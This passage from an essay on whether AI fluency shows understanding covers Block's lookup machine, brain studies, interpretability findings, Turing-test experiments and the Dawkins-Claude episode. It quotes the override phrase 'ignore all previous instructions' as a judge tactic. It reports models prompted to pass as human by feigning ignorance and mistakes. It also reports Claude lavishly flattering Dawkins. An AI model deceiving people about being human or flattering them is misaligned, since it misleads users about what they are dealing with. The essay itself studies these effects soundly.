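3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored sequences that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
4. The judge types again. The machine finds the sequences that begin with all three sentences so far, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

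This machine would pass Turing's oral examination on the sonnet, because a programmer would have foreseen the question about Mr Pickwick and written a good answer. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. The person at the other end of the radio thinks about the question after hearing it, whereas the machine's programmers did all their thinking before the test began.

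One reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But it is hard to see how its behaviour would differ from an intelligent person's. A machine recorded last year would lack this week's news, but so would an intelligent castaway. If the judge tells the machine the news, its table already contains a sensible response, since it covers everything a judge could type in an hour.

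### What the size of the table proves

Suppose a conversation has 100 words, and any of 10,000 words could fill each place. The number of possible sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole sequence, the full list would need 10³²⁰ universes. Most of the sequences are gibberish, and removing them would still leave too many to store. If only ten words made sense in each place, 10¹⁰⁰ sequences would remain, or 10²⁰ for every atom. Block calculates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for a longer conversation of 100 sentences.

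He also looks for ways to reduce this number. Restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English only reduces 10⁴⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹³. Another way is to store shared openings once and prepare a single reply to each thing the judge might say, but if the judge types half of the 100 words, the machine still has to prepare for 10²⁰⁰ possibilities.

Block's main reply is that the machine doesn't have to be buildable, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and such a definition fails if even an imaginary machine can satisfy it without being intelligent. That reply works against the definition, but it doesn't weaken conversation as evidence. A machine that can't exist never gives a fluent answer, so it can't lower the likelihood ratio. A sceptic about real systems needs a mindless program that someone could build.

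Dennett raised a version of this objection at a conference in 1978. He proposed counting a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block answered that this proposal gives up the original position, because it judges the system partly by what happens inside. Block was right, but the concession is small, because an observer can rule out the full table by arithmetic, without inspecting the system.

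A real system that can talk about anything therefore has to compress, which means using the same machinery for many different conversations. GPT-3, for example, has only about 10¹¹ weights for every input anyone might type. DOCTOR compresses far more severely. Its script covers every sentence in English, and plenty that aren't English, with a few dozen keywords, because it ignores most of what people type. So compression alone doesn't show that a model like GPT-3 has grasped something general, as some people think it does.

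Compression rules out a complete table, but not a very large stock of shallow rules. Block suggested a hybrid, with a modest number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's for everything else. He thought it might do as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. A sceptic can describe a language model as a huge hybrid of this kind, with memorised passages for familiar topics and millions of rules of thumb for the rest.

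Such a system could easily write sentences that nobody had written before. If it built each reply from an opening, a middle and an ending, with 1,000 patterns for each, its 3,000 patterns would yield a billion different replies. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study which found that most sequences of five or more words written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, didn't occur in its training text. New wording shows that a model isn't just reciting, but showing understanding takes much more.

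The argument from size is much stronger for some subjects than for others. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two twenty-digit numbers, but the method children learn for adding them takes only a few lines to write down. A system that reliably adds such numbers almost certainly has a general method, because a table of all the answers would be too large to store. Success at small talk is weaker evidence of a general method, since a system can manage much of it with a few thousand rules and a pleasant manner.

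### Command of language and the ability to use it

Mahowald and colleagues explain how a system could be fluent but have few other abilities by distinguishing formal from functional competence. Formal competence is the command of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers know, for example, that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't, and that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think and want.

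Formal competence, as Mahowald and colleagues define it, includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a sentence. They place general knowledge, such as what a picture shows or what usually happens at a wedding, under functional competence. A fluent system may therefore have a good deal of linguistic understanding and still be unable to draw the right conclusion.

Language models could recognise the correct form of sentences such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they had trouble with what follows from them, for instance that if the syntax has improved, so have the semantics. Models also produced remarks such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but a writer who was keeping track of whether Arthur had a dog wouldn't put them together.

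The evidence for separating the two competences comes mainly from studies of the human brain. Researchers scan people's brains to find the areas that respond to language, then check what else activates them. Mahowald and colleagues describe a network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people listen, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, follow computer code, listen to music or think about someone else's beliefs. Logic and arithmetic activate a different network, even when the problem is given in words. Patients with more damage to that second network tend to do worse on tests of solving new problems.

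People with global aphasia can still reason after losing nearly all their language, which shows that thought can survive without fluency. To doubt that a language model's fluency shows understanding, we need an example of the opposite, fluency without understanding. In semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, people keep the ability to speak but lose knowledge about the world. They may not know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when researchers test them with pictures instead of words. Semantic dementia is closer than Wernicke's aphasia to what sceptics suspect of language models, because it causes a loss of factual knowledge.

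Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) report in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. They infer that these areas work out how the words fit together without checking the result against what we know about the world. They call this shallow understanding, and argue that deep understanding requires the brain to pass the information on to other areas that represent people's minds, physical objects and places.

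Casto and colleagues give the example "More people have been to Russia than I have," which is easy to read without noticing that it makes no sense. They suggest that shallow understanding is enough for much of daily life, such as exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist. If so, fluent small talk is weak evidence of deep understanding even in humans. Casto and colleagues admit that their hypothesis has strong support for very few brain systems, with the best support for the system used to think about other people's thoughts. They add that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure depth of understanding from behaviour.

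Fluency is a good sign of thought in people because fluent speakers nearly always have working systems for reasoning and knowledge too, even though speech doesn't depend on all of them. A machine that learns from text might acquire fluency without those other systems. If so, fluency is weaker evidence of thought in a machine than in a person.

The brain evidence can't show that this has happened in a given model. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that people put so much of their knowledge into words that a model could learn a lot of functional competence from text alone. They also warn against the reverse mistake of concluding that a system that reasons badly must be bad at language. Their examples of failure, such as GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic on large numbers, date from 2024 or earlier. Models have since won olympiad gold medals, which requires functional competence.

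### Objections to the distinction

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) recommends the paper by Mahowald and colleagues but says that the models' performance doesn't support the distinction. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to the inference from the brain, arguing that adults may use separate mechanisms for language and thought even if the two didn't develop separately. Someone who plays chess after a stroke had decades of language before it. Language may also shape thinking in ways that tests on people with aphasia don't measure.

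This second objection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it partly favours the machines. If learning a language helps people develop the ability to reason, training on language might help a model develop it too. Mahowald and colleagues mention that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. But those children learn language among other people, so their case doesn't show that text alone would have the same effect.

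Others question the brain research itself. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, report that Murphy and Woolnough think it relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, while Forkel and Hagoort doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Hanna and colleagues then looked for the division inside five language models, using five formal and five functional tasks, and found mixed evidence. The parts of a model that handled formal tasks overlapped little with those that handled functional tasks, but the parts for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another. Still, the parts that handled one formal task could do other formal tasks better than functional ones.

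Casto and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, have also softened the original position. They call the boundary between the two competences "somewhat elusive", especially where meaning is concerned. They add that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, somewhat as brains do, without anyone building them in.

Sceptics about fluency need only show that a system can be good at the first competence and poor at the second, even if the boundary between them isn't sharp. GPT-2, for example, wrote grammatical sentences but was poor at using them. It is harder to tell whether a current model that does well at both uses its competence in reasoning when it gives a particular answer.

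### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggest that understanding may come in several distinct forms, each with its own strengths and limits. They cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of the 480 language-processing researchers who answered agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

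According to Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding depends on concepts, which are compact mental models of things, situations and causes that people build from little data. Mitchell and Krakauer compare this with astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short account of gravity as the cause. Language models seem to work differently, by exploiting an immense number of statistical correlations. That might be a new form of understanding, suited to problems where a great deal of knowledge has been recorded and getting the right answer matters most. Human understanding would keep its advantage where data are scarce and causes matter.

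Correlations in a test can mislead an examiner. In one test, a model is given an argument and must pick which of two statements fits it. One item argues that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be able to vote, and the choice is between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony." BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, whatever the argument was. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Unlike DOCTOR, which ignored the word "not" altogether, BERT used it, but as a keyword.

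Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "shortcuts" if they produced everything that human understanding produces. The term wouldn't make sense if understanding means drawing correct conclusions and coping with new situations. BERT's correlations were a shortcut because they stopped working when the clues disappeared.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer call for definitions of the different modes of understanding but don't define any or say how to test for them. Without definitions or tests, the claim that a model understands "in its own way" is compatible with any mistake it makes. Weizenbaum's suggestion that understanding should be good enough for a given purpose would help, since we could then list what each kind of understanding allows a system to do.

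### Three tiers of internal mechanism

Block's account had a similar gap. He thought his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted he couldn't say much about what that richness was. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to say which processes would count as understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism, and draw on experiments that look for these mechanisms inside models.

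The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. It requires a feature, an internal pattern that stands for one thing however people describe it. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents what the feature stands for. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages, and photographs.

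Beckmann and Queloz don't think such a response is enough. The feature must also be specific, responding most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge rather than to bridges in general, and the model must use it. To test whether the model used it, the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." DOCTOR has no comparable feature. It groups "mother" and "wife" as family words because Weizenbaum listed them, and the grouping only selects a stock reply.

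The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, requires the connections between a model's features to match the facts. In a simplified example, one strong weight could link a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco, so that activating the first activates the second. Real models spread such links over many weights. Facts also change, so a model may need to keep an internal record up to date.

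Othello-GPT, a small model, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves without seeing a board or the rules. A single move in Othello can flip several discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model nevertheless kept an internal record of the board, a small world model, and when researchers altered this record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Beckmann and Queloz warn that a board with 64 squares is far simpler than the open world, and that the model seemed to rely on its record less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough.

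Principled understanding, at the top, requires a compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases. The example is a small model that learned to add numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On such a clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

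Researchers found that the model had begun to represent the numbers as angles. A full turn of 360° corresponds to 113, so 55 is about 175.2° and 71 is about 226.2°. They add up to 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, the model gets the remainder without dividing by 113. To tell neighbouring answers apart, it repeats the calculation on several circles, with a step of 1 being a different angle on each, and outputs the number that matches the result on all of them.

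This is an example of the difference Block described. Early in training, the model was a small lookup table, and later it had a method for working out the answers. Both versions gave the same answers to the sums in the training data, so an examiner who used only those sums could not have told them apart.

Beckmann and Queloz say the method meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so. That seems too generous. An ordinary clock also adds hours by rotation, works for every case and stores no table, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. They could reply that the model discovered its method from examples, whereas a clockmaker designed the clock. But how a system got its method can't be the whole difference, since an exact copy of the trained model would presumably understand as much as the original. The clock lacks the abilities that go with the method,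 such as recognising when a problem calls for addition or noticing that an answer must be wrong, and so does the small model. A compact method is better seen as one part of understanding arithmetic, and a large language model might have many of the other parts.

### When good and bad mechanisms run together

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model can't be placed at just one of the three tiers, because it runs a "motley mix" of mechanisms at the same time, from memorised passages and crude rules of thumb to features, records and general methods. They compare this mix to a committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work in isolation.

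Even a simple sum can involve several processes. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that estimated the total at around 92 and others that computed its ending, including one that gave the last digit as 5. Together they give 95. This is more than parroting, though perhaps not understanding by a maths teacher's standards. People do something similar when they estimate a bill and then check the last digit.

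In other cases the mechanisms compete. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other parts that responded to the argument's content could outweigh it. Models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with the absurd conclusion that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. People have the same bias, but Beckmann and Queloz think they are better at noticing and overriding it. They also think that people try to explain as much as possible with few principles. Good scientists do this, but other people do it only some of the time.

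They conclude that even broad success in a model's behaviour can't reveal whether it relies on unifying principles or on "a swarm of shallow heuristics". This is right about success on familiar questions but too pessimistic about unfamiliar ones. Testing the clock-arithmetic model on new sums showed that it had memorised its answers, before anyone had looked inside it. The argument about apples and institutions can also reveal a system's method, because a system that follows the logic will accept it, while one that goes by what sounds true will not.

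## How much of the apparent understanding the listener supplies

In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford tested PARRY, a program that imitated a man with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews couldn't tell PARRY's from those of real patients. PARRY was more elaborate than DOCTOR, but its role helped it in a similar way. If a patient changes the subject abruptly or takes offence at a harmless question, a psychiatrist who expects paranoia can attribute this to the illness. The psychiatrists' failure to tell the transcripts apart therefore doesn't show how much PARRY understood.

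Weizenbaum thought that listeners supply much of the understanding they find in a conversation. Researchers can test this by having the same listeners talk to systems with very different abilities, or by changing how an answer sounds without changing whether it is right.

### ELIZA and GPT-4.5 in front of the same judges

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. Both tried to pass as the human. The judge had five minutes to decide which was which, and would be right half the time by guessing. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four games as the judge and four as the person being judged. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games,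 with a median length of eight messages.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA based on the DOCTOR script. The basic instructions told the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them recent news and details of the game. A longer set of instructions, the persona prompt, also told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played both with and without the persona, while GPT-4o played only without it.

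The table shows how often, in percent, judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the basic instructions and 73% with the persona. The model's weights and knowledge were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the instructions told the model to present itself, not from a better grasp of language.

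Judges took GPT-4o for the human 21% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time, although GPT-4o is far more capable. It can write a working program or explain a contract, whereas ELIZA's DOCTOR script can't distinguish "I am unhappy" from "I am not unhappy." A test that ranked systems by comprehension would put GPT-4o far ahead. Suppose you know that a witness is either GPT-4o or ELIZA, and a judge took it for the human. The likelihood ratio in favour of GPT-4o is 0.21 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.9, so the judge's verdict is almost no evidence of which it was.

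GPT-4o might have scored much higher with the persona. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier test in which judges talked to one witness at a time and took GPT-4o, playing a persona, for a human 77% of the time. That test was easier for the model because the judges had no real person to compare it with, but the result still suggests that GPT-4o's low score here reflects how it sounded. This is another reason not to read the scores as a ranking of comprehension.

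ELIZA's 23% also doesn't measure how many people thought it understood them. Many of the judges who picked ELIZA did so because it wasn't what they expected from an AI system. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI "would be so rude". Weizenbaum's users had never met a polite, well-informed chatbot, so they couldn't have reasoned this way. Other judges may have guessed or paid little attention.

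The result does support Weizenbaum on one point: the same rules that kept a therapy session going worked badly on people who weren't trying to help. His users were playing patients and gave the therapist the benefit of the doubt. Jones and Bergen's judges were trying to catch a machine and had a real person alongside for comparison, and they identified ELIZA as the machine 77% of the time.

### What the judges asked

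Turing imagined interrogators who would ask about chess, sums and sonnets. In 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, the judge made small talk about such things as the witness's day or job. In half, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, and that figure includes questions about the news. (A game could fall into several categories.)

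The judges' most common type of reason, at 27%, concerned the witness's style, such as a typo or "more 'humanly' language". Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Many judges cited only a feeling, for example that they "can just tell".

Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training data contain a great deal about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A system can answer a question about love from what people have written, even though the question seems like a good test because only a person could have the experience.

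The judges who did best were those who typed nonsense, hit random keys or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which are meant to make a model drop its role. But few judges tried these tactics, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether the tactics worked or whether better judges happened to use them.

Judges also tended to be right when they based their verdicts on how a witness handled questions. One judge noticed that a witness "always asks question back", which is what DOCTOR does in most of its conversations. Ignorance of something "that any AI should know" was another good sign that a witness was human. To be judged human, a machine therefore has to withhold some answers it could give, as Turing expected when he suggested that it would get sums wrong on purpose. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by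 making the kinds of mistakes people make, and says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style can't fully explain how a machine passes the Turing test, because it has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. They are right that slang and a few typos wouldn't have been enough for ELIZA to pass, since its replies often don't fit what the judge has said. But how demanding the comparison is depends on the judge. A machine can win on style if the judge chats about the weekend and then picks the witness whose style is more natural. The human witnesses also weren't told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen allow that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

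The models' poor scores without the persona may reveal more about their understanding than their wins do. GPT-4.5 was told it was in a Turing test and given a description of the game, but it often failed to work out how a person would write in that situation. Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Another possible explanation is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, and the habit may be hard to drop without detailed instructions.

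### When the conversation lasts fifteen minutes

Weizenbaum expected people to run out of excuses for a program's odd replies. Jones and Bergen tested longer conversations by repeating their experiment with 205 Prolific users, who played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each. The median conversation had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

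Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. ELIZA's rate had been 27% among Prolific users in the five-minute games, so the drop fits Weizenbaum's prediction. LLaMa's rate also fell, from 65% to 56%, but judges still did no better than chance against it. These comparisons are rough because the two experiments had different participants.

The extra time did little to help judges facing the language models. More small talk adds little evidence if the same habits of style produce every reply, and these judges did not have to ask harder questions as they went on, as an oral examiner would.

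Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how well people judged in any of the experiments. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies try experts, rewards for correct verdicts, practice with feedback, and conversations that last an hour or more. Their current results apply to ordinary people chatting for a few minutes and don't show that a determined examiner would fail.

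### Longer explanations for the same answers

People usually ask a chatbot questions to get answers rather than to find out whether it is human, so they have to decide whether to believe what it tells them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied that decision in 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct.

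For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanation but not the answer. They told each model to sound unsure, fairly sure or sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Responses without an explanation were about nine words long, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still if the explanation was long. But the extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 means guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to show that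 the explanations did harm.

One exam question asks what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound sure, it gave a confident explanation. When they told it to sound unsure, it said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible while they are stuck together. GPT-3.5 could write a fluent argument for doubting its own correct answer, so the fluency of its confident explanation is poor evidence that it understood collisions.

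The participants reasonably gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that readers' estimates would match the facts better if a model expressed doubt only when its internal probability for the answer was low. In their first experiment, readers were too confident about the exam questions because the models' ordinary explanations gave them little reason to doubt the answers. A model can also remove the doubt from a claim that someone else wrote, a problem that gives *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) its title.

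Most participants knew little about the subjects of the exam questions. A physicist would have spotted the mistake about the carts, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless to everyone. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which puts them in the participants' position. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, but a reader who can't check an explanation still has to judge it by how it sounds.

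A person who understands how someone thinks can often predict what they will say next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on a question. GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy, over 700 questions, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample is small, but the explanations made people feel that they knew how the model would behave while teaching them very little about it.

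### Labels and speed

People's beliefs about who wrote a text also affect how they judge it. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* reports that people trusted accurate AI-written medical answers more when researchers attributed them to a doctor. Experts also rated the AI's answers higher when they didn't know the source. Listeners can therefore underrate a machine's answers as well as overrate them, although the researchers worried mainly that people trusted inaccurate answers.

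The mental capacities people attribute to a language model also depend on how it is described to them, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports. In one of its studies, people who had help from a chatbot were more confident in their own answers when the chatbot was wrong (an average rating of 5.10) than when it was right (4.82). A likely reason is that the questions had wrong answers that seemed intuitively right. If so, the chatbot's mistakes were persuasive because they agreed with what people already thought.

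People also take cues from timing. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had participants watch humans or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each decision-maker was. Participants judged quick responders to be more confident, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. Hesitation often reveals doubt in people, but a chatbot's speed depends partly on the hardware and on how many other people are using it, so the same cue can mislead. Jones and Bergen delayed their machines' replies according to the length of the messages, because an instant paragraph would have revealed that a machine wrote it.

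### Richard Dawkins and Claude's reading of his novel

In a much-discussed example from May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins describes nearly two days of conversation with Anthropic's model Claude, which he renamed Claudia (*If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, Dawkins 2026). He gave it a novel he was writing, which it read in a few seconds. He writes that it then showed "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told it that it must be conscious.

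Dawkins infers from Claude's comments that it understood the novel, and from its understanding that it was conscious. Most of the argument that followed was about consciousness. Hoskin reports in *Dawkins's leap of faith* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Dawkins of confusing intelligence with consciousness. Someone can accept that criticism and still think Claude understood the book.

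An unpublished novel is in some ways an excellent test of understanding. The model can't have learned what to say from reviews or study guides, as it could with Shakespeare, and nobody is better placed than the author to notice a mistake about the plot. But the author also knows what he meant, and this can make a reader's remark seem more perceptive than it is. Suppose a reader says that the narrator's jokes conceal a fear of death. An author who had that in mind will think of the scenes that show it, and may assume the reader noticed them all. The reader may have noticed none, since the remark would suit many comic novels. Weizenbaum's patient similarly credits the psychiatrist who asks about boats with understanding he hasn't shown.

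Readers can't tell how specific Claude's comments on the novel were, because the essay doesn't quote them. It quotes exchanges on other subjects, and in several of them Claude praises Dawkins, calling one of his jokes "absolutely delightful" and one of his questions "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence. Bode (2026), in *Your Software Is Not Sentient*, thinks Dawkins was convinced mostly because the software complimented his work.

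Praise is poor evidence that a system has understood a book, since ChatGPT also praised essays by Amanda Guinzburg that it had never retrieved. But Dawkins had given Claude the text, and Claude may have said something about his characters that required a close reading. One easy way to check would have been to have Claude comment on his novel and four others, remove the names, and ask a friend who had read all five to match the comments to the books. He could also have moved a chapter and seen whether Claude noticed that the story no longer made sense.

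One of the printed exchanges can be checked against how language models work. Dawkins asked whether Claude had read the first word of the novel before the last, and it said it took in the whole book at once. It then compared itself to a map, which contains space without travelling through it. This is partly right, because the network can process many tokens of its input in parallel, but the comparison leaves out that Claude writes its reply one token at a time. Dawkins asks whether a being that could produce such a thought could really be unconscious, but he doesn't ask whether the thought is correct.

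Dawkins proposes that the more "prolonged, rigorous and searching" an interrogation is, the more a pass should convince us. His own conversations were long, but the extracts read more like talk between friends than an examination. He writes that he forgot he was talking to a machine and kept any doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. An examiner has to be willing to press a candidate on weak points.

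*LLMorphism* (2026) cites earlier research that found people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she asked for privacy. Dawkins, too, always knew that Claude was a machine. Quillette's *The Claude Delusion* (2026) reports that several critics thought he had fallen for the ELIZA effect. If they are right, the effect doesn't depend on ignorance or a lack of scientific training.

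In *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, Haggstrom objects to the "avalanche of mockery" that greeted Dawkins' essay, including claims that he had developed "AI psychosis". Dawkins had asked sceptics what more a machine would have to do to convince them, and mocking him doesn't answer that question. He repeated it when Hoskin interviewed him in November. But when asked whether he still believed that Claude was conscious, he said "I don't know" and added that he had "perhaps foolishly" stuck his neck out.

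Dawkins's question is hard to answer for consciousness, because people disagree about what a conscious machine would do differently. It is much easier to answer for understanding. A sceptic can ask the model to find a contradiction in chapter nine of the manuscript, or to say which later scenes would have to change if a character had never received a letter, and then check the answers against the text.

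### A poor judge can miss understanding too

The ELIZA effect doesn't prove that a model understands nothing, though critics who invoke it sometimes treat it as proof. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of an understanding mind that coherent and responsive text can create, by analogy with seeing a face in something that no face produced. That impression may be stronger than the evidence supports. But people see faces in photographs of real faces as well as in clouds, so we can't tell from their tendency to see faces whether a face was there.

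If Dawkins would have been just as impressed by a model that hadn't understood his novel, his reaction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave our estimate of Claude's understanding unchanged. A sceptic who wants to lower the estimate needs other evidence, such as a mistake that no one who understood the novel would make.

The judges in the Turing test picked GPT-4o as the human about as often as they picked ELIZA, missing a real difference between the two systems. Their verdicts reflect the questions they asked more than the systems themselves.

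Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that models' explanations conveyed little of the information the models had about which of their answers were likely to be right. They recorded the probability each model assigned internally to its answer, as well as readers' estimates. When one answer was correct and another incorrect, the models' probabilities were higher for the correct one about 75% of the time on the exam questions and 78% on the trivia. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations rated the correct answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time.

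## Whether correct answers survive when the wording and details change

DOCTOR prints the same sympathetic reply whether users say they are unhappy or say they aren't, so adding one word shows that it ignores what the sentence means. Researchers test language models the same way. In a perturbation test, they change a question's wording or details and check whether the model's answer changes only when it should, regardless of how well the answer is written.

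Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives examples of both kinds of change. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. A system that relies on surface features will tend to change its answer when only the wording has changed, and to repeat its answer when a one-word edit has changed the meaning.

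### One problem with three endings

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on altered school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The researchers then added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185, with a tidy explanation of each step.

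The models may have learned that when a school problem mentions "but five of them", the solution usually subtracts five. The table compares that rule with the opposite one, ignoring anything after "but". The last row is an extra version of the problem in which subtracting is correct.

| What the problem adds about Sunday | Correct total | "Subtract the number after *but*" | "Ignore what follows *but*" |
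|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| but five were a bit smaller than average | 190 | 185 | 190 |
| but five were rotten and he threw them away | 185 | 185 | 190 |

Someone who understands the problem answers 190 to the plain version, and so does a system using either rule. That answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of which kind of system produced it. Each rule fails on one of the other versions, and only a system that considers what happened to the kiwis gets all three right.

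### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI with pairs of sentences like Terry Winograd's about the parade permit, in which changing "advocated" to "feared" changes who "they" refers to. He called them Winograd schemas. Working out what the pronoun referred to was meant to be easy for anyone who understood the situation and very hard for anyone who didn't.

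A system that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores 50%, the same as guessing. If examiners give credit only when both answers are right, it scores zero.

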